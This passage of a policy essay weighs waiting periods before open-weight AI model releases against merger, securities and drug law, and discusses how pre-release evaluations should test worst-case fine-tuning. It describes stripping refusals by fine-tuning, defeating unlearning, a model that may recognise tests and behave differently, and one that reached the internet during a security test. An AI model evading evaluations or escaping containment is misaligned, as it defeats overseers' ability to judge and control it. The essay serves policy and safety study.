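However, the average lag hides some of the rule's effect. In the worked example, the three lags average 115 days, which is longer than the wait, yet the rule still adds 45 days to one release. A frontier clock delays the open models that follow unusually closely behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, and a 90-day rule would have the most effect on a model like that. A legislator worried mainly about surprises would find this attractive, because the rule would not delay ordinary releases.

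The lag may change. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, expected it to widen as training costs rose, leading companies grew more secretive and good training data became scarcer. Epoch AI's average has since grown only from three months to four, while UK AISI found the gap in hacking skills narrowing. UK AISI also cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If a law fixes T in days, changes in L will make it more or less restrictive, and nobody can yet say which.

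### What closed use reveals

The main argument for an own-model clock is that months of real use expose problems while the developer can still fix them. The developer can study attempted misuse, such as that by the state-backed hackers OpenAI found among its users, to learn which of the model's skills to test more thoroughly before releasing the weights.

The recent cases support this argument less well than one might expect. Z.ai knew that GLM-5.3 was unexpectedly good at hacking on the day it launched the closed service. It wrote in the model card that the skill "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training. Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test. In both cases the warning came from testing, not customer use. Because deployment was closed, the developers could still act on the warning, which is valuable, but a developer that tests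 thoroughly and launches nothing has the same option.

Ordinary use also cannot show how a model behaves after fine-tuning. Withers warned that state actors could fine-tune a downloaded model on private collections of software exploits, giving it skills nobody saw in the original. A criminal who knows the weights will be public in 90 days has good reason to stay off a monitored service until then. A waiting period without incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the developer runs worst-case fine-tuning tests during it.

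Some dangerous uses take outsiders a while to find. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. This was 76 days after the closed launch and two months after the weights came out. Under a 90-day waiting period, the weights would still have been unreleased, though the hosted version's safeguards might have stopped the researchers from discovering this use.

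### The model from computer security

The 90-day figure has a precedent in how researchers disclose software flaws. They tell the affected parties first, give them a fixed time to repair the flaw, and then publish the details. *Thoughts on open source AI*, a forum essay, cites Google's attack on SHA-1, a widely used cryptographic function. Google announced the attack without enough detail for others to reproduce it immediately, giving people 90 days to stop using SHA-1. The deadline gives the affected parties a reason to act, and publication helps other researchers find related flaws.

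The essay adapts the procedure to open-weight models. Before publication, someone evaluates what new harms the model could enable, using every tool its users will have, including fine-tuning and access to the best closed model. The results go to the government, a monitor or the affected parties. All of them then work to make society robust to the model before the developer may publish it. For instance, if the model writes convincing phishing emails, they make sure a reliable free detector is widely available. If it can guide a novice to a pathogen, they make sure DNA suppliers screen their orders.

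In this version the developer is not allowed to set a deadline. If a defence takes ten years, the weights stay private for ten years, and somebody has to certify that society is ready, which effectively makes the proposal a licence. The lack of a deadline also removes the pressure that makes disclosure work in software. As a commenter on the essay objected, other companies would have little reason to strengthen their systems or certify anything. The author suggests fining companies that delay, and claims only about 50% confidence in the whole plan.

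A fixed deadline would restore the pressure and turn the proposal back into a release mandate. The developer would disclose the model's dangerous skills on day 0 and could release the weights on day 90, whether or not defenses were ready. A deadline suits hacking better than biology because a software company can often fix a flaw within 90 days, while closing a gap in the screening of DNA orders may require legislation in several countries. Disclosure can itself be hazardous in biology, where, according to the essay, researchers tend to discourage open discussion of weaknesses.

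The essay's optimism also rests partly on an outdated scenario, in which open models are two years behind the best closed model, and that closed model watches for attacks and stops them. The author thought a lag of about two years was realistic when Llama 2 was the leading open model. With a lag of four to seven months, defenders have a much smaller advantage.

### The case against holding open models back

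In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an article for the magazine AI Frontiers, Brooks (2025) objects to any policy that keeps open models a step behind the frontier. Brooks wants powerful open models permitted by default and restricted only where they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. The evidence for restriction should also meet a minimum standard of confidence, and Brooks argued in August 2025 that it did not. Brooks's reasons were that experts disagreed widely about the catastrophic risks, that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and that other defences still worked, such as banks blocking suspicious payments and companies controlling the ingredients of weapons.

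On this view, restriction leads businesses and public agencies to depend on a few firms for the best models, which Brooks calls "digital feudalism". Brooks cites the 140,000 derivatives of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen that developers had already shared as a sign of what people do with available weights.

Since then, GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks have shown an advantage that is hard to call negligible. The attacks demonstrate a capability, not a recorded harm, so they don't fully meet Brooks's standard. But by the time harm is recorded, it is too late to stop the release, which is a reason to accept weaker evidence for a 90-day delay than for a ban.

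Others dispute the principle. MacCarthy would hold developers of open and closed models to the same duties. Özcan and colleagues favour selective openness, partly because careless choices now could rule out safe openness later, when models may be harder to govern.

The strength of the objection also depends on which clock the rule uses. A 90-day frontier clock would not delay most open models. A 90-day own-model clock would push a developer that now publishes at launch, four months behind the frontier, to about seven months behind with every model. Brooks's complaint about an enforced gap is accurate for this second rule. Legislators could soften the effect on research by requiring leading labs to publish small "analog" versions of their frontier models after a specified lag, as *Position* (2025) proposes.

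Brooks accepts that governments could, if necessary, require third-party evaluation before release, shared findings and a documented decision to publish. The disagreement with supporters of a waiting period is narrower than the rhetoric suggests, because a developer that must complete an outside evaluation before publishing will wait some weeks even if the law sets no waiting period.

A different difficulty, according to Commey, is that a delay holds back only people who have no other route to the same capability. In Commey's model, an actor who finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year still lacks one after t years with probability e^(−λt). The illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who can steal or copy models, and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute, so a long restriction favours the attackers. After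 90 days the figures are 79% and 84%, a much smaller difference. Amateur attackers have almost no other route, so the wait would hold back nearly all of them for its full length.

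## Waiting periods in merger, securities and drug law

US law already makes companies wait before they complete a large merger, sell new securities to the public or test a new drug on people. In each case the company may go ahead when the time runs out unless the government has acted. Selling the drug requires government approval, so drug law has both a waiting period and a licence. These rules are decades old, and economists have measured what happened when Congress exempted many mergers from the wait.

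### Mergers

Until 1976, companies could complete a merger first and fight the government afterwards. Stapp (2019) recounts in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, and the government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR) of 1976 lets officials challenge a deal while the companies are still separate, which avoids having to unwind it later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026).

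Under the U.S. Code, the buyer and the seller both notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days. The period starts when the agencies receive the completed forms, or incomplete forms with an explanation of the gaps. According to the FTC, whichever agency takes the case can then end the wait early, let it run out, or send both companies a "second request" for documents and data.

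A second request bars the companies from closing until they have substantially complied and a further wait, normally 30 days, has passed. If the request arrives on day 30 and the companies take 45 days to comply, they may close on day 105. The agency cannot extend the wait again on its own, but a court can, and the companies can agree to more time. A company that finds the request too burdensome can petition a senior official who has no direct responsibility for the case.

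The companies must supply the information, but an agency that wants to stop the merger has to persuade a federal court to grant an injunction. If the agency stays silent, the deal may close, but that does not make the merger legal, and the government can still sue over it years later.

Most deals pass quickly. Companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal year 2025, according to the FTC, and the agencies issued 41 second requests, about 2.1% of the total by the National Law Review's count. The agencies took 18 enforcement actions, according to MLex's *US DOJ, FTC issue Fiscal Year 2025 Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* (2026). The paperwork takes time even for deals that raise no concern. The trade group ACT (2026) cites the FTC's estimate that a form introduced in February 2025 would take an average of 105 hours to complete, compared with 37 for the old one. A federal court in Texas struck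 down the new form a year later.

### What happened when Congress raised the threshold

HSR applies only to deals above a certain value, and in 2001 that threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies still had to report, and mergers between competitors with other mergers. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while the number of such deals between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann infers that the prospect of review had been deterring rivals from proposing mergers. Over ten years the change concentrated more than $50 billion of US output, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019).

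Stapp accepts that the higher threshold increased merger activity but denies that the study shows harm. The study sorted companies into industries by four-digit government codes, which are often far broader than the markets in which companies compete. It couldn't separate harmful mergers from beneficial ones. And the government blocked so few mergers, about 13 a year before the change and nine after, that any effect on blocking would be hard to detect.

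Wollmann's later study, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers the first two objections for one industry, US dialysis clinics. Their markets are local, and they compete on quality because Medicare sets most prices. About 4,000 clinics changed hands between 1996 and 2017, and only about half of these transfers were reportable. When a reportable acquisition would have left a highly concentrated market, the FTC forced a sale in up to about 90% of cases. It almost never did so for exempt acquisitions, even those that created a monopoly. After exempt acquisitions that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%.

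Wollmann then modelled a rule requiring companies to report every dialysis merger. The rule would have produced an estimated $2.1 billion in benefits, mostly by deterring mergers, for $10 million in agency costs. The model leaves out the companies' own costs, but these would probably not change the conclusion. Even at $100,000 for each of the roughly 2,000 exempt clinics, they would total $200 million. Dialysis is a favourable case for notification, though, because clinics are small, patients can't travel far and lapses in quality can kill.

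Exemption may also have made companies more secretive. *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (Wollmann) covers more than 123,000 US mergers between 1994 and 2011, almost 60% of which had no published price. After 2001, the number of mergers without published prices rose by nearly 50% relative to those with them. Law firms had been warning clients that announcing a deal could draw the authorities' attention to it.

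Other work complicates the claim about deterrence. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2024), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, studied purchases of publicly traded companies, whose market price makes it hard to disguise a deal's value. They found no bunching of deals just below the reporting threshold, which would be expected if buyers were avoiding review. But buyers in unreported deals cut research, patenting and investment more than buyers in reported deals of similar size. The difference was concentrated among buyers that had not yet been through a reported merger. Notification may therefore work partly by making companies expect continued scrutiny, even when it doesn't stop them merging.

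*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* also associates the higher threshold with more same-industry deals and more repeat buyers, but finds very different responses in goods and service industries. Because the responses vary so much, they are a poor basis for predicting the size of any effect on AI developers.

### Securities

A company that wants to sell new shares or bonds to the public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describing the business and the investment. Under the U.S. Code, the statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing, or earlier if the SEC agrees. If the company amends the statement before then, the 20 days start again, unless the SEC consented to the amendment or ordered it. Companies that want the SEC's comments before they sell commonly use amendments to keep the statement from taking effect.

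The SEC can refuse to let a registration statement take effect if the statement is incomplete or inaccurate on its face, but it must give notice within ten days of filing and offer a hearing. If it later finds a false statement or a misleading omission, it can issue a stop order, which suspends the registration until the company corrects the problem. These powers concern only the quality of the disclosure, so a company may sell shares in a business that will probably fail if it describes the business truthfully.

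The company therefore has to disclose, and the sale proceeds unless the SEC identifies a defect and intervenes. A stop order halts further sales, and buyers who relied on a false statement can seek compensation. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it investigated carefully, according to CertFuel, a study site for securities examinations. Like carmakers' self-certification of their vehicles, the system relies heavily on the consequences for companies that make false declarations.

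Under an equivalent rule for open-weight models, a developer would have to file its test results, including those from worst-case fine-tuning, and could then publish the model after 20 days unless the filing was incomplete or false. A developer could report alarming results and still publish legally. Disclosure protects investors because they can read it and decline to buy, but the victims of an attack carried out with an open-weight model cannot opt out of the risk.

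The filing would still help officials and defenders prepare, but publishing it could also help attackers. Merger law avoids a similar problem by keeping HSR filings confidential, with exceptions for legal proceedings and Congress. A rule for AI could require a full confidential report to the government and a shorter public one.

The SEC's power to accept an amendment without restarting the 20-day waiting period would also be useful for AI. An agency could use a similar power for changes that only strengthen a model's safeguards, so that developers would not delay fixing faults during the wait.

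### Drugs

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application describing the planned trials. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the trials may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the agency agrees. The FDA must impose a "clinical hold" to stop the trials from starting, and any other comments it sends the company are only advice.

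Unlike an antitrust agency, the FDA can block a drug trial, or stop one that has already begun, without first going to court. When it wrote the rules for these clinical holds in 1987, one commenter asked that most holds take effect only after the company had exhausted its appeals. The FDA explained that it had designed the procedure for reviewers with little time to decide. The company must submit the evidence, and the agency must act if it finds the evidence inadequate. A similar rule for AI would be a form of licensing, because the agency could veto a release, even though it could also approve one by staying silent.

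The U.S. Code forbids anyone to market a new drug without the FDA's explicit approval and requires the applicant to submit full reports of studies on the drug's safety and effectiveness. The FDA has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, though the two can agree on a longer period. If the agency misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market, and the delay harms the company and any patients the drug would have helped.

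Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, cites drug trials as a precedent for independent testing of AI. The precedent is imperfect because the applicant supplies the studies. The independence comes from the FDA, which reviews those studies and can refuse approval.

Around 1960, a new drug won approval automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, who joined the agency in 1960, described the system in a memoir published by the FDA. Only about a dozen medical officers reviewed applications, several of them half-time. A reminder went round on the 59th day because the staff feared a drug might reach the market if someone was "asleep at the switch". Kelsey understood that this had happened once.

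One of Kelsey's first applications was for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on sale in Europe, and her supervisors thought it would be easy. Kelsey, a chemist and a pharmacologist each found deficiencies, and many of the clinical reports read more like testimonials than studies. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes how the FDA could declare an application incomplete if it explained why, which reset the clock for another 60 days. The company sent more material, but it was still inadequate. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal reporting nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for some time, and she asked for more proof of safety.

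Researchers in Germany and Australia later linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of babies. The drug never went on sale in the United States, but the near miss helped pass the 1962 law that transformed drug regulation, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*.

Advocates of stronger review can cite this case, but two details matter for release mandates. First, the FDA kept the drug off the market by resetting the clock, so a nominal 60-day wait gave a determined reviewer something close to a veto. Second, the reviewers did not discover the birth defects, which came to light during the delay among people already taking the drug elsewhere. A waiting period after closed deployment similarly relies on early use to reveal harm, though criminals can avoid a monitored service.

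### What carries over to model weights

The table compares the four rules.

| Activity | Wait | If the agency stays silent | Who must show what | What can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | 30 days, and normally 30 more after the companies answer a second request | The deal may close | Companies supply information; the government must persuade a court | The government can sue later, but separating the companies is slow |
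| Sale of new securities | 20 days, restarting after most amendments | The sale may proceed | The company discloses; the SEC must find a defect | The SEC can stop further sales, and buyers can seek compensation |
| Drug trial | 30 days | The trial may begin | The company supplies evidence; the FDA must impose a hold | The FDA can stop the trial, but not reverse injuries |
| Drug marketing | 180 days for a decision or the offer of a hearing | The drug stays off the market | The company must prove safety and effectiveness | The FDA can withdraw the drug |

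In the first three rows, silence counts as permission, which is tolerable partly because the government can intervene later. Antitrust officials who miss a harmful merger can sue to break it up. If officials miss a dangerous open-weight model, a lawsuit can punish the developer but cannot retrieve the weights. The case for advance review is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for mergers, and a lapse in that review would do more damage.

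A legislature could respond by making the first period longer, or by giving the agency enough staff to examine every covered model. Adding staff looks feasible, since the antitrust agencies screen about 2,000 deals a year and only a few developers publish leading open-weight models. But more staff or time helps only if the tests are informative. The FTC can use market shares to estimate how much a merger will concentrate a market, but no measure of a model's danger has a comparable record.

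The merger studies also show only what notification achieves when the government can go to court. HSR requires companies to report deals, but separate laws make anticompetitive mergers illegal, and the rivals in Wollmann's study refrained from merging because they expected the government to block them. A duty to notify an agency and wait before releasing an open-weight model would probably deter less unless another law let a court stop the release. Without such a law, an official who reads an alarming report can only warn defenders, publicise the danger or try to persuade the developer.

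A legislature could add that power without requiring licenses by letting the agency seek an injunction in defined emergencies. The developer could publish unless the government convinced a judge in time. This would put the burden on the government, as in merger law, and a judge would have to weigh the constitutional objections to restricting publication.

### Designing the clock

Under a release mandate, the developer may publish if the agency does not respond by the deadline. A model could therefore be released by accident, but the remedies are mostly clerical. The FDA must tell a drug company in writing when it received an application, so neither side can dispute when the 30 days began. An AI agency could do the same, and the law could require a named official to record a decision before the deadline. Merger law also makes it harder for an agency to delay the start of the waiting period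 by repeatedly demanding a complete form, because companies can start the clock by explaining why something is missing.

Early termination of the waiting period spares harmless releases most of the delay, but companies cannot count on it if officials can grant or refuse it at will. The antitrust agencies suspended it in early 2021, as Edwards recounts. It matters most after a second request. Petrizzi and Johnson explain that companies may then be unable to close a deal even after the agency has lost interest in it, because they have not finished answering its questions. An AI statute could give developers a right to release early once an independent evaluator finds nothing alarming.

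The second request is a better template for extensions than the old drug rule. A reviewer with a specific concern could ask for specific evidence once, and a final period of fixed length would begin when the developer supplied it. Any further delay would need a court order or the developer's consent. This limit would have made it harder to hold thalidomide back, but it would prevent an agency from delaying a harmless model indefinitely. The limit would be less risky if the agency could get an emergency injunction.

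Thresholds need the most care, because exempt activity largely escapes enforcement. Congress exempted small mergers on the assumption that they could do little harm, but the dialysis study found monopolies among clinics worth a few million dollars each. A threshold based on training compute might similarly exempt a small model that is unusually good at biology. Developers might also train just below the threshold. Aggarwal and Baxamusa describe earlier research that found private companies' sale prices clustered below the HSR threshold, apparently because the parties manipulated them. Outsiders usually can't observe a developer's training compute, so a compute threshold would need records that officials could inspect.

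Some features of merger law reduce these problems. HSR counts a buyer's successive purchases of the same company together, so a buyer can't avoid review by splitting a deal in two. A rule for models could add up the compute from successive rounds of training. Congress also tied the merger threshold to national output, and by 2026 the threshold had reached $134 million. Automatic adjustment is riskier for AI because a threshold that rises as training runs grow could exempt a model with the same dangerous skills as one that needed review a year earlier. Wollmann suggests a simpler form for small deals, and a similar form for models below the threshold would at least give officials notice of a release.

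## What an evaluation of an open-weight model has to test

A waiting period gives officials time to read test results, but the results help only if they reflect what people could do with the published weights. Tests of the model as shipped often don't. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. One test required long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, and an official who saw only that score could have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge. After OpenAI trained the refusals away and trained the model further in biology, it beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%.

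Most risk evaluations consist of prompting a model and reading its answers. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, 2025) points out that such tests can set only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. If a thousand prompts produce nothing dangerous, another still might, and a user who has the weights can also change the model itself.

### Capability, safeguards and tools

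An evaluator therefore has to test what the model can do once its refusals are removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* defines a "safety gap" as the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards. Its case study covered Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights, and the gap was wider for larger models. So tests of the shipped version are least informative for the largest models, which a release mandate would be most likely to cover.

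Removing a model's refusals exposes only the capabilities it already has. A determined user may also train the model in a dangerous subject, so a worst-case fine-tuning test includes both steps. Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight models need lower danger thresholds than closed ones, because a capability that is tolerable in a monitored service may not be tolerable once anyone can download the model and extend that capability.

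The durability of a model's safeguards matters mainly if the model is dangerous without them. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for "unlearning" hazardous knowledge. Compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safeguards, but Casper and colleagues note that research on durability has mostly tested fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it for other purposes, and that standard tests often fail to detect this.

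*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) presents software that tests a model throughout a hostile fine-tuning run instead of only before and after. This can show whether the safeguards fail early, while the model's general abilities are still intact. But a model that resists thousands of fine-tuning steps may sound safer than it is, because, as Casper and colleagues observe, an attacker might run those steps in minutes for tens of dollars. One skilled team can also strip the safeguards and post the modified model for everyone else, so durable safeguards are more likely to delay misuse than to prevent it.

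People also use models with web search, code and specialist software. Developers can filter a subject out of a model's training data, but Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them effectively when given a relevant text. A test of that model without a search tool would have missed this ability.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

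OpenAI's researchers studied how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models, and how much more capable someone could make it with more effort. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have built such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's most effective training methods.

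OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. It then trained one version in biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles in which the solver breaks into deliberately flawed software. It did not release either version. OpenAI compared them with three open-weight rivals (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and its own closed model o3, which it had already rated below its "High" level of danger. The table shows the biology version's results.

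| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that textbooks leave out | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |
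| Four tests run with SecureBio, on average | About level | 3–5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing |

The model still fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had built training examples for that skill. Most of its improvement in biology came from removing its refusals and giving it a browser.

Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless the testers gave hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

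Wallace and colleagues estimated that giving the model 367 tries at each professional puzzle would raise the share it solved to 75%. That many tries may be practical for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an intruder on a live system.

Based on these results, OpenAI judged that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, though Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that it might advance them slightly. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests.

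### How far to trust the inference

The finding about marginal risk is in one respect stronger than it looks. OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, gpt-oss, so the comparison overstated how much of an advance it was and erred on the side of caution.

The baseline is a bigger problem, because it moves with each release. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days, so a model that only matches the best open one may still be very capable. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small advances could take open models to High or beyond, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. A mandate could require comparisons with both current rivals and a fixed level of capability.

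OpenAI also chose the tests, the imagined attacker and the comparison models. Its outside reviewers had more influence on how thoroughly it drew out the model's abilities than on which tests it ran. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of METR's seven recommendations on drawing out those abilities but only two of its six requests for more evaluations.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe the assumed attacker before they test, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These assumptions can decide the result, since a test that allows the attacker a week and $1,000 will probably find less than one that allows a year and $1 million.

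Attackers' methods will also improve after the weights are released. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their tools were basic, and that they had not tried adding back the hazardous material OpenAI filtered out of the original training data. The hacking results have become dated especially quickly. In 2025, no model in the study could make progress on the simulated networks without hints. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had completed a 32-step simulated attack, and in October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on Firefox. Those models are stronger than gpt-oss, so their results don't prove that anyone could now get more out of gpt-oss. But the general clumsiness that held gpt-oss back is disappearing in newer models, and fine-tuning may add more to a model that isn't clumsy.

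Even better methods would not prove that a model is safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A law that demanded proof of safety might therefore stop developers from publishing any highly capable model, but they can obey a law that demands specified tests and an honest report.

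### How many developers test this way

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Newer work consists mostly of tools such as TamperTest, which let outsiders run similar tests but do not require developers to run them before releasing a model.

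In May, RAND, a US research organisation, published a wider survey, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. In it, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluation practices were built for closed models and overlook the distinct risks of open weights. They propose four criteria for "proportional evaluation" (PE1 to PE4) and apply them to 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. This agrees with Casper and colleagues' finding, but the two papers are not fully independent because Casper worked on both.

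Thirty-seven families in 16 months is more than two a month. Requiring a study on the scale of OpenAI's for each would be expensive, and wasteful for weak models. Tse and colleagues suggest matching the effort to how the model compares with the best closed models: the most intensive tests and an outside audit if it surpasses them, standard tests if it equals them, and simplified tests if it is well behind. This would save money, but it brings back the problem of a moving baseline. In two years, a model well behind the best closed models may be more dangerous than any open model today, yet it would get only the simplified tests.

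### Missed dangers and false alarms

An evaluation can pass a dangerous model (a false negative) or fail a harmless one (a false positive). False negatives can result from weak fine-tuning, missing tools, or a model that recognises the test and behaves differently during it. False positives arise because testers cannot stage a real attack and have to use substitutes. Most of OpenAI's tests were harmless exercises that resembled difficult steps in an attack, and a model might do well on them without being much help to an attacker. A model may also have found the answers instead of working them out, so OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to its hacking puzzles.

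An evaluation that misses a danger does more harm when the weights are open, because the developer cannot withdraw them. The harm from a false alarm is roughly the same for open and closed models, since the developer loses time and pays for more tests but can still release the model later.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for the choice of test. Suppose developers test 200 models, ten of them dangerous, and hold back any that fail. A test of the shipped model misses 50% of the dangerous models and flags 10% of the harmless ones. A worst-case fine-tuning test misses 10% and flags 30%. Each false alarm causes one unit of harm, and each missed dangerous model causes five units if its weights are closed and 50 if they are open.

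| Invented figures | Test of the shipped model | Worst-case fine-tuning test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Harmless models flagged | 19 of 190 | 57 of 190 |
| Total cost if weights are closed | 5 × 5 + 19 = 44 | 1 × 5 + 57 = 62 |
| Total cost if weights are open | 5 × 50 + 19 = 269 | 1 × 50 + 57 = 107 |

With these numbers, the simpler test is better for closed models and the worst-case test for open ones. The worst-case test produces 38 more false alarms and four fewer misses, so it is worth using whenever a missed danger is more than 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

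However, only nine of the 66 models that the worst-case test flags are dangerous. When dangerous models are rare, most flagged models will be harmless even if the test is fairly good, so a flag is a stronger reason to investigate further than to abandon a release. The real error rates are unknown, and measuring them would require a large set of models already known to be dangerous or harmless.

### What an outside evaluator needs

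An evaluator who can reach a model only through the developer's service cannot run most of these tests. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that researchers who fine-tune models or study their internals mostly need the weights, because closed services offer very limited access for these purposes. The table shows what each kind of access allows.

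| Access | What the evaluator can test | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Answers to prompts, and tasks with tools | Abilities masked by refusals or the host's filters |
| Hosted version without refusals | What the model can already do | What further training would add |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | Some effects of further training | Effects of merging, compression and training the service does not allow |
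| Weights | Any change that a user could make | What was in the training data |
| Weights and training records | Whether test questions were in the training data, and what an attacker could put back | Anything missing from the records |

An evaluator who has a version of the model without refusals doesn't have to repeat work that a careful developer has already done. Training records matter because model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered out, as Casper and colleagues complain.

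Evaluators also need computing power and skilled staff. If the law assumes an attacker with millions of dollars to spend and the evaluator has $50,000, the test will probably understate the danger. The developer's engineers could do the fine-tuning to the evaluator's specification, but the evaluator would then have to trust that the engineers tried hard.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) ranks audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and at level 4 an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and a move soon to level 2 for the leading companies. Level 2 uses more confidential information and relies less on the company's own statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

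Giving outsiders the weights before publication creates a risk of theft. If the developer publishes on schedule, a thief gets them only a few weeks early, but if the tests give the developer a reason to withhold the model, a stolen copy could defeat the purpose of testing. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting sensitive information by showing it only to some members of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Evaluators could fine-tune a model under similar conditions, on the developer's machines, without taking a copy away.

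## Who evaluates, by what deadline, and what a bad result does

A law that requires evaluation before release must specify who runs the tests, who chooses and pays the tester, when the results are due and what happens if they are bad. In mid-2026 the United States had settled none of this, though developers could submit models to CAISI voluntarily. *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, describes what happened when another company found a way around the guardrails of Fable 5, an Anthropic model. That company alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations. On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended the model worldwide, and it later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. The directive could work only because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers.

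### The choice of tester

CAISI already tests models for the government on a small scale, so Congress could make that testing compulsory. It could instead license private firms, which the American bills call independent verification organisations (IVOs), and have developers hire them. Or it could place government staff inside the companies to test models during development.

Sexton thinks either CAISI or IVOs could evaluate the models. CAISI could use classified information more easily than a private firm. But agencies can take years to make decisions, while developers release new models every few months, and a president could misuse an agency's power over releases. IVOs would be better insulated from the White House, but they might approve models too readily because the labs they audit would be paying them. Fathom, which supports independent verification, is more confident about IVOs. It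 expects competition to improve the firms' methods, and wants the government to revoke the licence of any firm whose work proves unreliable in practice.

The Institute for Security and Technology, by contrast, argues in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that government testers might be faster than a private testing industry, as well as more independent, because there are only about five frontier labs and the private industry would have to be built from scratch.

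A rule for open weights would probably cover more developers than that. The RAND survey's count implies about 28 families of open-weight models a year. CAISI's budget is $15 million, according to Sexton. If it spent all of that on those families and nothing on closed models, it would have about $540,000 per family, far less than the attacker in OpenAI's study could spend. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, which would raise the amount per family to about $3.6 million. CAISI could also stretch its budget by checking weak models only briefly.

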